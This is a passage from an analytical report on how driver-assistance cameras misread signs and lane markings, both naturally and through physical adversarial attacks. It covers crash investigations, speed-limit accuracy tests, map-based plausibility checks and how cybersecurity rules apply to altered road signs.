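Without an attack, accuracy and deviation had a correlation of about −0.6 for each detector. A smaller deviation is better, so this means that the car stayed closer to the centre when accuracy was higher. In their 2022 paper, Sato and Chen take the correlation as a sign that improving accuracy may have made driving worse, which it doesn't support. The real problem for the standard score is the results under attack, where the correlation was between −0.27 and 0.08, so accuracy was almost no help in predicting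 how far a patch would move the car.

### Newer versions of openpilot

Openpilot no longer steers by lane lines, so the lane-bending calculation has no direct equivalent in current versions. According to *openpilot 0.9.7*, the model has directly output the desired curvature of the car's path since version 0.9.6, and version 0.9.7 also feeds the previous prediction back in as an input. An attacker could target that curvature instead. The defence by Jiao and colleagues would have to be rebuilt because it relies on separate lane lines and their confidence scores.

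No published study appears to have driven current openpilot, or any other production system, over a physical road patch in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a simulation with openpilot 0.9.7 by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. Their software changed the model's curvature output by 3% whenever the car crossed a marked area, without using an actual patch. This was enough to turn the steering by up to 10 degrees, a range they took from the Dirty Road Patch results.

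Without safety functions or a driver, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in every run with this change. Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor prevented 41% of these accidents, because the car was also approaching a vehicle ahead and braking stopped it before it left the lane. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48%.

This study assumes that a patch works and examines the consequences, so it can't show that the newer network is vulnerable. Its simulated car also drove poorly without any attack, crashing in 12 of 120 runs and coming within 7 centimetres of a lane line in one scenario.

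*Off the Rails* (2026) and *Beyond Crash* (2026) attacked other end-to-end models. *Off the Rails* tested patches on research planners using recorded drives, and the results varied widely. One planner's performance fell by at most 3.3%, although digitally altering its input images degraded it badly. In *Beyond Crash*, a sequence of changing patches steered a physical test vehicle left, straight on or right as the attacker chose, at both test locations. The patches appeared on a phone screen, which can change its picture at any moment, while a patch on the road has to work with a single pattern.

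## How often signs, lights and markings are misread without an attacker

A natural misreading is an error in reading a sign, light or marking that nobody caused deliberately. For example, genuine asphalt repairs can confuse a lane detector, as can the Dirty Road Patch, an attack that imitates them. The frequency of natural misreadings matters when judging attacks. If a car already shows the wrong speed limit every few dozen kilometres, one altered sign adds little to the errors most drivers experience.

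### Where natural misreadings come from

Sometimes the camera reads a genuine sign correctly, but the limit applies to another road or vehicle, such as an exit lane or a lorry with the sign on its tailgate. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from a 2025 owner's manual, lists signs between the main road and an exit, signs attached to other vehicles and minimum-speed signs.

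A speed limit may also apply only at certain times. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, under review since October, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the limits in active school zones. Those cars drive themselves, so they fall outside driver assistance. The petition also doesn't establish whether the software misread the signs or read them correctly and sped anyway.

Other errors come from objects that only resemble a sign or a light, such as a number on an advertisement or a low yellow moon above the road. Kia's list includes numbers and pictures on other signs. A Mobileye 630 PRO misread numbers on the lottery advertisement, and one of them was in the original design, so the case is partly natural.

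Wear and weather change how a genuine sign or line looks to the camera. Kia also mentions sun glare, tunnel entrances and weak headlamps at night. The most serious evidence about visibility concerns hazards in general rather than signs or markings specifically. NHTSA has upgraded its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in reduced visibility to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. According to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, Tesla's update to address the problem might have prevented only three of the nine.

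Lane lines can also be left over from an old road layout, or conflict with each other where a road divides. The car then has to determine which lines belong to its own lane. A better camera would not necessarily help with this, just as it would not necessarily help with an exit sign that the car already reads correctly.

### The Mountain View crash

On the morning of 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X was travelling south in the second lane from the left on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, with Autosteer and adaptive cruise control on. The leftmost lane was an exit, separated from the car's lane by a gore, the paved wedge between a main road and an exit ramp. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* reports that the car moved left into the gore and hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver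 died. The injuries were worse because an earlier crash had wrecked the cushion.

According to CollisionWeek (2020), the Tesla had been following another vehicle at 64 to 66 mph, with cruise control set to 75 mph. The car's log recorded that Autosteer began to steer left about 5.9 seconds and 560 feet before the crash.

According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, the system lost the lane lines and began to follow lines leading left, into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it detected a line on its right with high confidence. By then the car was nearly centred in the gore and was tracking the wide lines painted along both edges.

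Those lines were real, and the car detected them correctly. They ran along both sides of the car, as lane lines do, but enclosed an area where nobody is supposed to drive. Rejecting unusually small lines, as Jing and colleagues suggested, would not have helped. The car sped up as it approached the barrier, probably because the vehicle it had been following was no longer ahead.

The forward collision warning gave no alert, the automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered. The NTSB gave two probable causes: Autopilot steered into the gore because of its limitations, and the driver failed to respond, probably because of a mobile phone game and too much trust in the system. The NTSB also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver's attention. A driver watching the road would have had several seconds to react, considerably longer than in the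 Keen Lab swerve.

ABC7 News reported that the car had also steered towards the same spot on earlier trips and that the driver had taken over each time to stay in the lane. A marking that repeatedly misleads a car at one place has much the same effect as an attacker's sticker. Tesla later improved the vision system and made the hands-off warnings more immediate, according to GlobalSpec.

### Shadows, repairs and reflections that look like lane lines

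Mountain View is a single case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 94 scenes in the CARLA driving simulator for *LanEvil* to measure how much ordinary marks disturb lane detectors. Some scenes were clean, and the others contained one of 14 misleading features, which the team calls environmental illusions.

| Group | Features tested | Effect on the camera image |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | Cracks, repairs, tyre marks, guard rails | Long marks or edges resemble lane lines |
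| Shadows | Street lights, fences, railings, overhead wires | Dark stripes, or bright ones where light passes through gaps |
| Reflections | Sun, street lights, other vehicles | Glare hides lines, and wet roads reflect white or yellow light |
| Traffic | Pedestrians, vehicles, bicycles | Road users cover the lines |

At some sun angles, sunlight passing through the railing forms bright lines on the road with the colour and shape of painted lane lines, which is the closest natural equivalent of a false-lane attack.

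The team trained the detectors on 40,000 clean images and tested them on 50,292 others. The illusions lowered accuracy by 5.37% on average and the F1 score, which penalises both missed and invented lines, by 10.70%. Shadows lowered accuracy the most, by 7.39%. In the expanded 2026 version of the study, Zhang and colleagues report almost the same results, with an average drop of 10.49% in F1. They also asked vision-language driving models questions about the scenes. The quality of the answers, as scored by a GPT model, fell by only 2.03%, and traffic affected the answers more than shadows did.

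An average drop of about 5% could mean a small error in every image or complete failure in one scene out of twenty. Only a large error that lasts for many images steers a car out of its lane. In the team's driving simulations, wrong decisions by openpilot and Apollo led to crashes, so at least some of the errors were dangerous. The simulations don't establish how often such crashes would happen.

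The drops may also be larger than a production system's, because the training images contained none of the illusions, whereas a carmaker that trains on real roads will include plenty of shadows and repairs. Zhang and colleagues used software to find images on which a detector did badly, cut out areas where its attention did not match the real lines, and mix those areas into the training images. In the 2026 version, this improved the detectors' results under illusions by 4.23%, so part of the weakness probably came from the training data.

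Human drivers also have trouble with some of these conditions. When choosing which illusions to include, Zhang and colleagues consulted US and British crash records, which list shadows, dazzling reflections and obstructed views as contributing factors.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

The main investigation of Full Self-Driving by NHTSA, the US regulator, covers errors involving both traffic lights and lane markings. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) breaks down the reports that led to it. Some complaints alleged several errors, so adding up the rows would count those complaints more than once.

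| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Carmaker crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on, or failing to stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight on from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the six red-light crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the problem was repeatable. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that junction.

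Some of these errors may not be misreadings, because a car can read a red light correctly and still drive on if the software that decides what to do is faulty. In some of the crashes, the car stopped completely before entering the junction, which suggests that it registered the red light at first. However, some owners complained that the car failed to detect the light or displayed the wrong colour, which would be a misreading.

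In December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla to state for each crash how the software had classified the signals, signs and markings, whether that classification was correct and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with Full Self-Driving on. By then it had received 62 complaints and identified 14 crash reports and four media reports. Without the mileage, these reports from almost 2.9 million cars could indicate either a rare error or a common one that few owners report.

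Tesla took longer than planned to answer NHTSA. In January, it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). The keyword search had returned many unrelated records, so this is not a count of violations. NHTSA then gave the company until 13 April to describe its own tests and its changes to the software (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). By late 2026, no recall appears to have followed, and NHTSA does not appear to have closed the investigation or moved it to the next stage.

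### How often cars show the wrong speed limit

In a British road test, the vehicle-testing organisation Thatcham Research measured error rates for speed limits by driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y on many kinds of road for more than three weeks. The test covered a little over 4,500 miles (about 7,200 kilometres), according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Awan (2026) reported the results in June in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*.

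Thatcham tested the cars' intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the current speed limit. It measured the share of the distance over which the display was correct, as EU approval does, and the share of limit changes that the car displayed correctly. It disregarded delays of up to two seconds, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

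| Car | Distance with correct limit | Limit changes shown correctly | Limit changes missed or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | 25.7% |

The scores differ because a short error covers little distance. Suppose the limit changes ten times on a 50-kilometre route, and the car shows the wrong limit for 500 metres after two of the changes. The display is correct for 98% of the distance but at only 80% of the changes.

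Comparing the two scores also gives a rough idea of how long the errors lasted. If every wrong limit had stayed on the BMW's display until the next change, the display would have been wrong for roughly 9.7% of the distance. It was wrong for 1.61%, so an error lasted on average no more than about a sixth of the typical distance between changes. By the same calculation, errors lasted about a ninth of that distance in the Tesla and about a third in the MG, which made more errors and also took longer to correct them.

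Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph in either direction, whereas the BMW's were much larger. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist on British public roads (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). Some of the low numbers may have come from real signs on private land, such as a car park beside the road, but that doesn't explain the 100 mph reading.

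Al-Ani said the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, and with illuminated LED signs, so its 17.4% includes map errors and missed signs as well as numbers the camera misread. The displayed limit is still the more useful measure for comparison with attacks, because it reflects the output of the whole system.

Three cars are a small sample, though Thatcham estimates that their systems represent 10% of those in new cars, according to Autocar. Euro NCAP had judged speed assistance "adequate" in the MG and in the BMW 5 Series, which it grouped with the i5. That test included 60 miles on the road. Euro NCAP's revised programme covers about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries and should produce better figures for more cars.

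### One altered sign among the ordinary errors

To turn Thatcham's percentages into errors per 1,000 kilometres, one needs to know how often the limit changes, and the published results don't say. The calculation is simple once a figure is assumed:

errors per 1,000 km = limit changes per 1,000 km × share of changes missed or wrong

| Car | A change every 10 km | A change every 5 km | A change every 2 km |
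|---|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 10 | 19 | 49 |
| Tesla Model Y | 17 | 35 | 87 |
| MG ZS | 26 | 51 | 129 |

On roads where the limit changes every 5 kilometres, the Tesla shows a wrong limit, or misses a new one, about 35 times per 1,000 kilometres. If someone altered one of the 200 signs along that distance so that the car misread it every time, this would add only about 0.83 errors per pass (1 − 0.174), because the car would have got that sign wrong in 17.4% of passes anyway. A driver who passed the sign once in 1,000 kilometres would see 35.6 errors instead of 34.8, an increase of 2.4%. If the alteration worked in only 58% of passes, as McAfee's tape did in its tests, the increase would be 1.2%.

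However, a commuter who drives 40 kilometres a day, passing the altered sign once each day, encounters it 25 times in 1,000 kilometres. That single sign adds almost 21 errors to the original 35, an increase of more than half.

These figures apply only to speed limits. Thatcham did not measure how often production cars misread stop signs or follow the wrong lane line, and the NHTSA reports don't give the distance driven, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Without an attacker, these errors could be much rarer per kilometre than misread speed limits, in which case one successful attack would stand out far more.

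### When the attacker chooses the place and the error

One objection to this comparison is that it counts all errors equally. Most natural misreadings of a speed limit do no harm. For example, the display shows 40 instead of 50 for a few hundred metres, and the driver ignores it. An attacker can choose a dangerous place and a large error, such as 85 instead of 35. By this argument, a low average number of attacks is a poor measure of the danger.

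In the calculation above, a driver who passes the altered sign once encounters about 35 natural errors for every 0.83 that the attacker adds. The attack therefore doubles the total expected harm if its error is about 42 times as harmful as an average natural one. This is quite possible, because if only one natural error in 100 affects the car's speed, an attack that reliably made the car accelerate would easily exceed that factor.

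It is much harder to say whether an attacker could rely on such an effect, because the attacker chooses the sign but doesn't control the driver or the traffic. McAfee's Tesla accelerated only after the driver double-tapped the lever, and a car ahead would have held it back. If a car only displays the wrong speed limit, a deliberately caused error is no more harmful than an accidental one.

Natural errors can also be large or harmful. Thatcham's cars displayed 100 mph with no attacker involved, and Awan reports Thatcham's warning that such a reading could cause sudden acceleration or braking in a car whose cruise control uses it. Errors also recur at particular places. The Model X steered towards the same gore on several trips, and several of the red-light incidents happened at the junction in Joppa. Cars are more likely to make errors where lanes divide or roads cross, and an error there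 can be fatal. An average over 1,000 kilometres understates the danger at these places, just as it understates the danger of an altered sign.

Knowing where a car makes mistakes doesn't always keep a driver safe. The Mountain View driver had corrected the same error there before but didn't react on the day of the crash. Familiarity with natural errors might also make an attack harder to notice, since a driver who often sees wrong speed limits has little reason to suspect that someone has altered a sign.

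The average misreading rate is a good measure of how often a driver will see a wrong speed limit, and one altered sign hardly changes it for most drivers. A better way to judge that sign's danger is to compare it with the worst places for misreadings without an attacker, where cars with the same software can repeat an error until someone changes the road or the software.

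## Checking camera readings against maps and other evidence

A plausibility check compares a camera reading with a map, other sensors or traffic rules before the car acts on it. The car can then reject a wrong speed limit without knowing what misled the camera. The second source doesn't have to be more accurate than the camera, but it must not fail in the same cases. If each source is wrong in one of 100 cases and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in about one of 10,000. If the same cause misleads both, they can be wrong together in one of 100 cases, and the second source then adds no protection.

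### From two speed limits to one

Carmakers publish only parts of the procedure, but their documents show the main steps:

1. The camera reads the number on the sign and any plate below it. For a limit that applies only in wet weather, BMW describes a further check in training material for its 7 Series: the system looks at whether the wipers are on.
2. Satellite positioning gives the car's location, and the software matches it to a road on the map.
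3. The software looks up the limit stored for that road, including any hours when it applies.
4. It decides whether the sign applies to the car's own road. BMW's system drops the limit for a motorway exit once the car has driven past, but only if the map is up to date.
5. It selects a limit to display. In the S-Class, Mercedes-Benz also passes this value to the speed limiter or the adaptive cruise control.
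6. It decides when the limit has lapsed, for example because the car has turned into another road.

Owner's manuals rarely explain what happens when the camera and the map disagree. Most describe using the map to fill gaps in the camera's readings. According to Volvo Cars' *Road Sign Information and Sensus Navigation*, the car uses the mapped limit when it detects a sign that only implies a limit, such as a city boundary sign, or when an earlier limit has presumably lapsed and no new sign has appeared. Mercedes-Benz's *Function of Traffic Sign Assist* (2020), for the V-Class van, describes a similar rule for a sign that has not been repeated. Renault's *Detection of road signs* describes a system that relies mainly on the camera and, in some countries, uses a map to interpret signs such as those at town entrances.

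*Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues, 2010) gives the complete rules of an early prototype. The prototype normally accepts any limit the camera reads on a sign without a supplementary plate. After the car moves into an exit lane, the prototype accepts only lower limits. It uses the mapped limit only when the last accepted reading is too old and no nearby road has a different limit.

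Under rules like these, a new camera reading overrides the map. If McAfee's Tesla had followed them, its reading of a taped 35 sign as 85 would have overridden a correct map. A map used this way fills gaps in the display but doesn't check the camera's readings.

The S-Class warns a driver who is about to miss a stop sign only if the evidence is clear, for example because the camera has detected more than one stop sign or the map confirms the sign. The map is the better confirmation, since a pattern that fools the camera once could fool it twice. Requiring such evidence protects against a false stop sign but not against a hidden one, because the camera then detects nothing for the map to confirm.

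A car can also show no speed limit instead of choosing one. According to Tesla's *Speed Assist*, a page of the Model Y manual, this may happen when the system has low confidence in the limit it has, and the speed warnings then stop.

### What European rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires intelligent speed assistance to show the driver the current speed limit and either warn of speeding or control the speed. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021) calls these rules the first regulatory standard for this technology anywhere. The rules have applied to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new cars since 2024.

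The limit may come from signs, signals sent by road infrastructure, map data or a combination of these. The regulation describes a camera with satellite positioning and digital maps as the preferred and most reliable option. In a road test, normally 400 kilometres long, the car must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance and at least 80% on each of three types of road. A car could therefore be wrong for 40 kilometres and still pass. In Thatcham's British test, the MG showed the correct limit for 91.3% of the distance, above the 90% mark, but missed or misread about a quarter of the limit changes.

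The regulation treats the warnings as advice to a driver who remains responsible:

| Function | Required response | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing display with a sound | Flashes within 1.5 seconds. The sound follows after 6 seconds just above the limit, or 3 seconds at 30% above it, and lasts at most 5 seconds | Slow down, or cancel the sound if the carmaker allows it |
| Stiffer accelerator pedal | Starts within 1.5 seconds | Press harder |
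| Speed control | Starts reducing power within 1.5 seconds | Override it by pressing the accelerator harder |

The driver can switch the whole system off, but it comes back on at the next start. These provisions reduce the harm when the system's speed limit is too low, but they don't help when it is too high, because the car doesn't warn a driver who exceeds the real limit but stays under the false one.

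A separate test is meant to make sure that cars recognise temporary speed limits at roadworks. Testers put up at least three numerical speed-limit signs that are not in the car's map, and on public roads these must differ from the usual signs. The car has to display each new limit within two seconds of passing the sign, so a car that rejected every reading that differed from its map would fail.

A more selective check, which accepts lower limits at once but requires more evidence for a large increase, could probably pass the test. The test car has to approach each sign at more than the speed shown, as a car might when it reaches a temporary reduction. However, the general duty to recognise numerical signs covers increases and reductions alike.

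Approval under these tests is not evidence that a car can resist an attack, because the accuracy requirements cover only signs without significant damage, and the European Commission lists vandalism as an example of such damage. Testers may also disregard a false reading caused by a very lifelike picture of a sign.

### When 35 becomes 85, and when it becomes 45

A selective check weighs how often the map is wrong against how often the camera is wrong. For each possible limit, the software multiplies two numbers:

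chance of this limit, given the map × chance of this camera reading, if the limit is true

It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so that the results add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule, and each result is called a posterior probability.

Suppose the map gives a limit of 35 mph. The rates in this example are illustrative. The camera's are roughly those of an early system described in *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009), which missed about 10% of signs and misread about 1%, leaving 89% read correctly. If the 1% is spread evenly over five wrong limits, the camera has a 0.2% chance of reporting each one. The map's rates are invented. When it gives 35 mph, the true limit is 35 in 95% of cases, 45 in 2% and 85 in 0.01%.

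| Camera reading | Possible true limit | Chance given the map | Chance of the reading | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 35 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.0019 | 95.5% |
| 85 | 85 | 0.01% | 89% | 0.000089 | 4.5% |
| 45 | 35 | 95% | 0.2% | 0.0019 | 9.6% |
| 45 | 45 | 2% | 89% | 0.0178 | 90.4% |

The table leaves out other speed limits, which would barely change the results. When the camera reads 85 mph on a road mapped at 35, the car should keep 35. The camera is rarely wrong, but it is even rarer for a road mapped at 35 to have a limit of 85.

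When the camera reads 45 and the map lists 35, the same calculation favours the camera by more than nine to one, because councils do change limits from 35 to 45. The check would therefore accept the reading if an attacker had altered a 35 sign to read as 45.

The calculation uses the natural misreading rate of 0.2%, but the camera might misread an altered sign more than half the time. The car can't identify which signs someone has altered, and it would be wrong to treat them all as suspect. With these rates, rejecting the 45 would more likely be correct only if attackers had caused the camera to misread more than about one in 60 of these signs as 45. A carmaker could still require more certainty for some actions than for others. For example, a 90% chance that the limit is 45 may be enough to display it but not to accelerate to it.

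The calculation must also account for dependence between readings. Two images of the same sign show the same tape, so the second adds little evidence. Each reading of 85 is 445 times as likely on an 85 mph road as on a 35 mph road (89% divided by 0.2%). If the software treated the two images as independent, it would multiply the odds by 445 for each one. The second image would then raise the posterior for 85 from 4.5% to 95%, and the check would accept the false reading.

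### Where maps fail

An old map makes the camera's errors harder to reject. Suppose the mapped limit of 35 is correct in only 80% of cases and the true limit is 85 in 0.1%. The posterior probability that a camera reading of 85 is correct then rises to 36%. Mazda's *How to Use the Traffic Sign Recognition System (TSR)* lists outdated maps and wrongly mapped signs among the causes of failure. BMW of North America's service bulletin *Navigation System* (2020) lists mismatches between posted and mapped limits among the errors customers may notice. The European rules require map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. After that the owner may have to pay, but the carmaker must ensure that the system stays reliable for 14 years.

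Even a new map may not contain the temporary speed limit at roadworks, so the car depends on its camera, and signs there are often hard to read. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a prototype on about 35 minutes of driving past 39 speed-limit signs in construction zones. The prototype recognised 21 of them, with one false detection and no misread numbers. Night-time rain and fog caused most of the problems. It also read the correct limit from all three electronic message boards that the camera captured clearly, but four others were blurred or only partly visible. Nearly all the prototype's errors were missed signs, and a map that holds only the permanent limit can't supply the missing temporary one. A check that also rejected the camera's correct readings would put road workers at risk.

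Parallel roads can cause camera and map errors at the same time. Tesla warns that the Model Y may show a motorway's speed limit when the car is on a street beside it, or the reverse. BMW acknowledges that neither the camera nor the map in its 7 Series system could distinguish between parallel roads, so the system could show the limit from a sign on the other road.

In road tests by Bargeton and colleagues, the camera and the map made the same error. The car had taken an exit with a limit of 50 km/h, but the camera read an 80 sign that belonged to the main road, and the map also gave 80 because it placed the car on that road. A calculation that treated the two sources as independent would have assigned 80 a higher confidence than either source alone. The prototype kept the correct limit because it had detected the lane change and accepted no increase in the limit while in the exit lane. Bargeton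 and colleagues report successful tests in several such situations but give no success rate.

Crowd-sourced maps are built from the readings of passing cars, so they can become a less independent check on the camera over time. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, reports that Mobileye responded to McAfee's test by naming crowd-sourced mapping among the technologies that would back up the camera in autonomous vehicles. Such a map is a good check when a sign has just been altered, because earlier cars saw the original. If the alteration stays, however, the same misreading from many cars looks like a real change in the speed limit.

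Suppose a map adopts any limit that most of the last 100 cars reported, and each car misreads the taped sign 58% of the time, as McAfee's did. If the errors are independent between passes, the map has about a 94% chance of listing the limit as 85 after 100 cars. The map would then match the camera's misreading, so comparing the two would not reveal the error. Using cameras of different makes would make this less likely, since a mark that causes one make to misread a sign may not affect the others. A map that took its limits from the road authority's records would avoid the problem.

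### Other evidence about a lane

A false lane line gives the car no number to look up, so the check has to compare shapes and directions.

A detailed map can store each lane's direction of travel, so the software can place the detected lane on the map and reject it if it leads into a lane for oncoming traffic. This requires precise positioning. The Tesla that followed Keen Lab's stickers into the oncoming lane moved 5.1 metres sideways, so a position accurate to within a metre would have shown that it was in the wrong lane, while an error of five metres could have hidden the mistake. Comparing the lane's heading with that of the mapped road is less sensitive to position, but at a junction a different heading may only mean that the car is turning. The software may also reject a correct lane at roadworks, where a diversion can send cars into what the map records as the oncoming lane.

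The Mercedes-Benz S-Class can warn a driver who goes the wrong way along a slip road or a one-way street. The manual describes this as a warning for no-entry signs, so the warning depends at least partly on the camera. The driver has to correct the mistake.

The paths of other vehicles can be used to check the detected lane without a map. If three cars ahead continue straight while the detected lane bends left, the lane is doubtful. If vehicles approach head-on within the detected lane, it is almost certainly wrong. Human drivers are unlikely to follow a faint mark that only a neural network mistakes for a line, but cars with the same software might, and their paths would then make the false lane look correct. The check doesn't work on an empty road. European rules already allow speed assistance systems to take other vehicles' movements into account when anticipating a change in the speed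 limit.

A car can check a detected lane against the edges of the road, since a lane that crosses a kerb or a guard rail can't be right. This check could catch a road patch that steers a car towards a barrier. It would not have kept the Tesla at the crossroads out of the oncoming lane, because that lane also lies between the edges of the road. The car needs to detect the edges with something other than the camera that detected the lane, or one misleading image could shift both the detected lane and the detected edges.

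### An attack on maps built while driving

Some cars use online map construction, which builds a map as they drive, instead of comparing camera readings with a stored map. A neural network combines images from cameras around the car and draws the road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as seen from above. This map can't serve as an independent check on the camera readings because it comes from the same images.

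In September 2025, *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* showed how to exploit the networks' tendency to draw symmetrical roads. The paper tested images nobody had interfered with, from 100 scenes where one road edge turned away and the other ran fairly straight, such as forks and merges. A model called MapTR drew a symmetrical road in 31 of them, according to the results table (the text gives 35), and another, VectorMapNet, did so in 60.

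The researchers trace the bias partly to training data, in which only about a fifth of the scenes were asymmetrical. The design also contributes, because the network uses each line it draws to help place the others. When a turn isn't clearly visible, the network may draw that edge straight, like the opposite one.

The attacks use a bright light or a printed patch beside the road to disturb the view of the turn. One version makes the network draw a straight edge, which removes the turn from the map. The attacker searches for the best interference by minimising the average distance between the edge the network draws and a mirror image of the opposite edge. Another version shifts the edge outwards, so the planned path turns too early and crosses the real edge.

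| Result with MapTR, 100 scenes | No interference | Random search | Light attack | Patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the route became unreachable | 27% | 33–34% | 44% | 44% |
| A planned path crossed the real road edge | 10% | 11–22% | 27% | 21% |

The 44% and 27% that the abstract gives as the attack's effect are totals, and the increase is 17 percentage points in both cases. The random search, which tried light positions and patches without using the symmetry weakness, raised the rate of unsafe paths to 22% with a light. Much of the increase with a light therefore came from dazzling the cameras rather than from the bias.

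The researchers also computed attacks on MapTR and tried them on VectorMapNet. The share of scenes with an unreachable route rose by up to 15 percentage points, but the rate of unsafe paths hardly changed. In an end-to-end driving model that also draws a map, the average error in the planned path rose from 0.77 to 3.71 metres. Adding lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reduced the attack's impact but did not remove it. The attack did not alter the lidar data, but the network still relied on the cameras to recognise parts of the map.

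For the physical tests, the researchers drove a car with six cameras at eight places on closed roads. MapTR wrongly drew the road as straight at one place without interference, at all eight with the light and at seven with the patch. Early turns were harder to cause. The light succeeded three times and the patch twice. The patches failed at night. The researchers recorded images at each place and fed them to the model, so they tested whether the maps were wrong but not whether a car would steer by them. In one test with traffic, a passing vehicle that briefly blocked the view of a turn was enough to cause the error, so it can also happen without an attack.

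The study didn't test a production system. According to the study, a car could mislead others by uploading a corrupted map to a shared map, but it didn't demonstrate this. Extra training on 2,471 asymmetrical scenes reduced the share of unreachable routes under attack by up to 11 percentage points and the share of unsafe paths by up to 3. This training makes the network better at drawing forks, but the map still depends on the same cameras.

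## How manufacturers answered and what counts as a vulnerability

Tesla and the camera maker Mobileye did not dispute that stickers or tape had misled their systems, but they denied that this was a fault they had to repair. Part of the disagreement comes from using "vulnerability" for three different things: a weakness that an attacker can exploit, a limit on what the system can do, and use of the car in conditions it was not built for.

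### Vulnerability, performance limit and misuse

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a binding set of vehicle cybersecurity rules, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat can exploit, and a threat as anything that might cause an unwanted and possibly harmful incident. Neither definition requires the attacker to break into the car's computer.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a separate standard for performance limits. It deals with hazards that arise when no part has failed but the specification is incomplete or the sensors and software aren't good enough for the situation. It applies especially to emergency functions and to driving automation from Level 1 upwards, and it covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. It excludes cybersecurity threats and what it calls feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly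 violate the intended use.

| Event | Who caused it | Category | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera misreads a worn sign | Nobody | Performance limit | ISO 21448 |
| A driver uses lane centring at a crossroads | The driver | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 |
| A driver climbs into the back seat while the car steers | The driver | Probably feature abuse | Not ISO 21448 |
| A stranger puts tape on a sign | An attacker | Security vulnerability | Security rules |

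These categories sort events by cause, so they do little to describe the weakness. If a streak of dirt crossed the 3 on a 35 sign exactly where McAfee put its tape, the camera would receive the same image and read the same 85. ISO 21448 covers the dirt but excludes the tape, although a better classifier would solve both problems.

One event can also belong to several categories. When a Tesla followed Keen Security Lab's stickers across a junction, an attacker had placed the marks, the network was probably too sensitive to lane lines, and the driver was using Autosteer on a kind of road the manual excludes. Calling the case "misuse" is therefore accurate but incomplete.

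The split creates a risk that no team in a company will handle a case such as a taped sign. Performance engineers can refer it to the security team because someone altered the sign on purpose, and the security team can send it back because nobody hacked a system.

### Which rules cover an altered sign

Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs cybersecurity approval before it can sell a new type of vehicle. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. The manufacturer has to assess a long list of threats, and road signs do not appear in it.

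The closest entry covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A sticker works in much the same way, since the sensor stays intact and correctly records falsified surroundings. However, the entry comes under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, which don't include road signs. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023) records that the member countries adopted a supplement in June 2023 to improve the examples of spoofing. The examples in the current text are false radio messages and false satellite-positioning signals.

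The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the listed threats. After the published tests on Teslas, a carmaker could hardly argue that altered signs were an unknown risk. It could still argue that they aren't a cyber threat, since the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and tape on a sign doesn't touch any component. But the same definition includes protecting the vehicle's functions, and reading signs is one of them. The broader reading seems better, though the wording is open to dispute.

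Some of the listed remedies also fit signs badly. Against false messages, the regulation requires the car to verify that a message is authentic, which no car can do with a painted sign. Against falsified driving data, it suggests comparing information from different sources, which amounts to a plausibility check and would work for signs too.

Many manufacturers meet the regulation by following ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. It covers a company's organisation, its engineering work over the life of a vehicle and its duties after production. It also includes a method for assessing risks, so a company could follow the standard carefully and still conclude that an altered sign poses too small a risk to need a fix.

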